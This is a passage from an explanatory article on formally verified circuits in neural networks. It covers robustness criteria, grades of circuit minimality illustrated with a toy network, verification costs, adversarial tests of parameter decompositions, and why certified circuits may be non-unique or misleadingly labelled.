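All verified circuits are robust by construction. They are only slightly larger than the sampled ones, so in these small regions a few extra components were enough to remove the disagreements. When the region was five times as wide, verified circuits for the digits needed about 29 of the 34 components, and no sampled circuit was robust. A circuit guaranteed over a wide region may therefore include most of the network.

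The failure rate of sampled circuits also depends on the criterion for robustness. In the table, a circuit is robust only if the score of the correct class stays within a fixed tolerance. When the correct class only had to keep half of its original lead over the runner-up, 73% of the sampled digit circuits were robust.

### How small a circuit can be

A verified circuit could still contain unnecessary components, so Hadad and colleagues define four grades of minimality. They illustrate them with a toy network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. Its six components compute

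- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = 1 if x₁ and x₂ differ, and 0 otherwise
- v₆ = 0.

The network outputs 1 if an odd number of components equal 1. The two copies of x₁ cancel, as do v₄ and v₅, so the output always equals x₂. These four circuits all reproduce it exactly:

| Circuit | Grade | What the grade requires |
|---|---|---|
| v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅ | Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component breaks the circuit |
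| v₁, v₂, v₃ | Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it |
| v₂, v₄ | Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it |
| v₁ | Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components |

Removing components one at a time can stop at the circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃}, because v₂ and v₃ can only be removed together. Hadad and colleagues prove that a single pass through the components reaches a subset-minimal circuit if adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful. The toy network doesn't meet this condition, because v₁ alone is faithful but v₁ with v₂ is not.

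The condition holds if the circuit must be input-robust and patching-robust at once, the patching region contains the input region, and the components can jointly take any combination of the values they can take separately. Real networks will often fail the last requirement, because two neurons that read the same pixels usually have some pairs of values that no image produces.

Finding the smallest possible circuit is harder. The method searches for small groups of components whose removal breaks the model. Under the same condition, every faithful circuit must contain at least one component from each group, which sets a lower limit on its size. On the digit network, some circuits from the single pass reached this limit, so they were as small as possible. Checking all groups of up to three components took thousands of proofs per image.

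The main obstacle is scale. Even on the digit network, which has 10,479 parameters, verification failed to settle some questions within the 45-second limit. In the patching experiment on small photographs, 31% of the final checks on ordinary circuits timed out even with a limit of 120 seconds, and the reported robustness rates exclude those cases. Transformers remain a major challenge for these tools, and even if a verifier could handle GPT-2 Small, a single pass over its 32,491 connections could take 17 days at 45 seconds each.

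The proof also covers only the circuit it starts with. Three other images of the same class could lead to a different circuit with an equally valid proof. The voting method addresses this dependence on the images, but it does not prove that a circuit's output matches the model's.

### Demanding too much robustness

A stricter requirement would let an adversary choose which components outside the circuit to switch off. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) trains a method to meet this requirement approximately, but argues that meeting it fully could rule out good explanations.

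One method splits the weights of a small language model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces that add up to the original weights. About 10,000 pieces are in use. A second network predicts which pieces matter at each position in a text, on average 205 per position. Removing any combination of the others, wholly or partly, should then leave the output unchanged.

The requirement exists to exclude fake explanations. Without it, someone could invent a separate piece for every text, fitted to reproduce the model's output on that text when all other pieces are absent. These pieces would form a lookup table unrelated to how the model works. They would fail the test because they would interfere with each other when several were active. Pieces that pass can be combined, because those that explain one text do not disturb the explanation of another.

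When a model packs more circuits into a layer than the layer has neurons, the unused circuits add a little noise to the output. Suppose 10,000 unused circuits each add or subtract 0.001 at random. Their contributions mostly cancel, leaving a total of about 0.1. An adversary who removes only the negative ones leaves about 5,000 positive contributions, which add up to 5. The explanation then fails the test, even though the unused circuits hardly matter in normal operation.

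Bushnaq and colleagues make the adversary use the same removals for a whole batch of texts, so it has to find systematic flaws instead of noise in a single text. They suggest requiring only as much robustness as an analyst's planned edits and experiments need, but say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much that is.

Their own decomposition falls well short of full robustness. They measured the damage by the KL divergence, which is zero when two models make identical predictions:

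| Steps the adversary takes | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, giving all 50,277 possible tokens the same probability would produce a divergence of at most 10.8. The adversary had to use the same removals for all 128 texts in the batch, so noise in individual texts doesn't obviously explain the failure. The researchers expect that better training could make the decomposition substantially more robust. The toy argument shows that some failures can be harmless, but it doesn't establish that these failures are harmless.

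Patching robustness avoids part of this problem because the components outside the circuit must take values that a single input in the region produces together, so an adversary cannot choose each value separately. The condition for subset-minimality does allow separate choices, because it assumes that every combination of values can occur.

The voting method can leave out parts of a mechanism that only some examples use. If each run contained a single prompt and a connection mattered for 30% of prompts, the connection would get about 30% of the votes. The method would abstain on it, even if the model relied on it for all of those prompts.

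### Other circuits and wrong names

A certified circuit may not be the only one. In the toy network, the circuit containing only v₁ and the circuit containing v₂ and v₄ share no components, yet both reproduce the output exactly for every input. An analyst who verified the first could report that the network copies x₂, while one who verified the second could report that it compares the two inputs and then corrects the result. Even a proof that a circuit is the smallest possible does not show that the full network relies on it more than on the alternatives.

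Stability under edits does not rule out a misleading cue either. Anani and colleagues found that their method often abstained on neurons that responded to an object's surroundings instead of the object. For digital watches, the neurons it kept responded to watch faces and dials, while those it abstained on responded mostly to hands and wrists. The method can exclude such neurons when the surroundings vary across photographs. But if all 50 photographs of crocodiles showed a river, a neuron that detects water could receive every vote, and it would still have a majority after one photograph was replaced.

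The researchers labelled each neuron in a separate step, by describing what the images that activated it most strongly had in common. The vote does not use these labels, so its result would be the same if a neuron labelled "watch dial" responded to any round object with markings. Testing the label would take different evidence, such as how the neuron responds to clocks, gauges and watches without a dial.
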